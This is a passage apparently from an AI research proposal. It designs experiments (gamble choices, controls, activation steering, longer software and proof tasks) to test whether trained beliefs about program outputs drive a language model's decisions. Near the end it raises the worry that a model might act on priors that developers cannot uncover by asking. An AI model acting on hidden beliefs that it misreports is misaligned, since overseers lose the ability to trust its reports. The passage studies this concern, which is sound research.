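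Training could make a copy more likely to choose gambles in general, or to favor the word "yes". Half of the gambles would pay if the program prints "no", to rule out these effects. The predictions below assume a guaranteed payoff of 0.5.

| | Gamble pays on "yes" | Gamble pays on "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 70% print "yes" | takes the gamble | takes the certain 0.5 |
| Believes 30% print "yes" | takes the certain 0.5 | takes the gamble |
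| Has only become fonder of gambling | takes the gamble | takes the gamble |

The wording of the choices should vary too, so that neither copy can rely on a familiar phrase. If each copy made 400 independent choices, and one took the gamble 60% of the time and the other 40%, the difference would be nearly six times its standard error. The researchers would still need several training runs for each condition, because training can make two copies differ by chance.

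As a further check, both copies should make the same choices when there are three scrambling steps, because a model can then work out the result in writing. They should also agree if the researchers tell them what the program prints. If the copies still differed after learning the result, training would have changed something other than their beliefs about the programs. The researchers could also gradually increase the computation they allow, to find the point at which the initial belief stops affecting the choice.

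The same copies could then do longer tasks that don't mention probabilities. For example, a copy might have to choose between two software designs, where the better choice depends on what a program prints. It could run the program first for a fee. Researchers would record which design each copy picks and whether it runs the program. In a mathematical version, they could train copies to expect different fractions of the conjectures in some family to be true, then measure how much effort each copy spends looking for proofs and for counterexamples.

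Steering would test the same link without further training. The researchers would find a direction that separates programs the model expects to print "yes" from those it expects to print "no". They would push along it only while the model reads the problem, before it starts to write, to avoid the ambiguity in Cox and colleagues' experiment. A push towards "yes" should make gambles on "yes" more attractive and gambles on "no" less attractive, while an equally strong push in a random direction should do neither.

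If a model's stated probabilities changed but its choices didn't, asking the model for its prior would be a poor way to predict its behaviour. It would be more worrying if only the choices changed, because the model would then be acting on a prior that developers couldn't discover by asking.

Even a clear effect would apply only to payoffs the researchers wrote into the prompt, and an objective a model acquires in training might work differently. To test that, researchers could train a model to pursue an objective for which the best action depends on what the programs print, then change what the model believes they print and see whether it pursues the same objective by different means.
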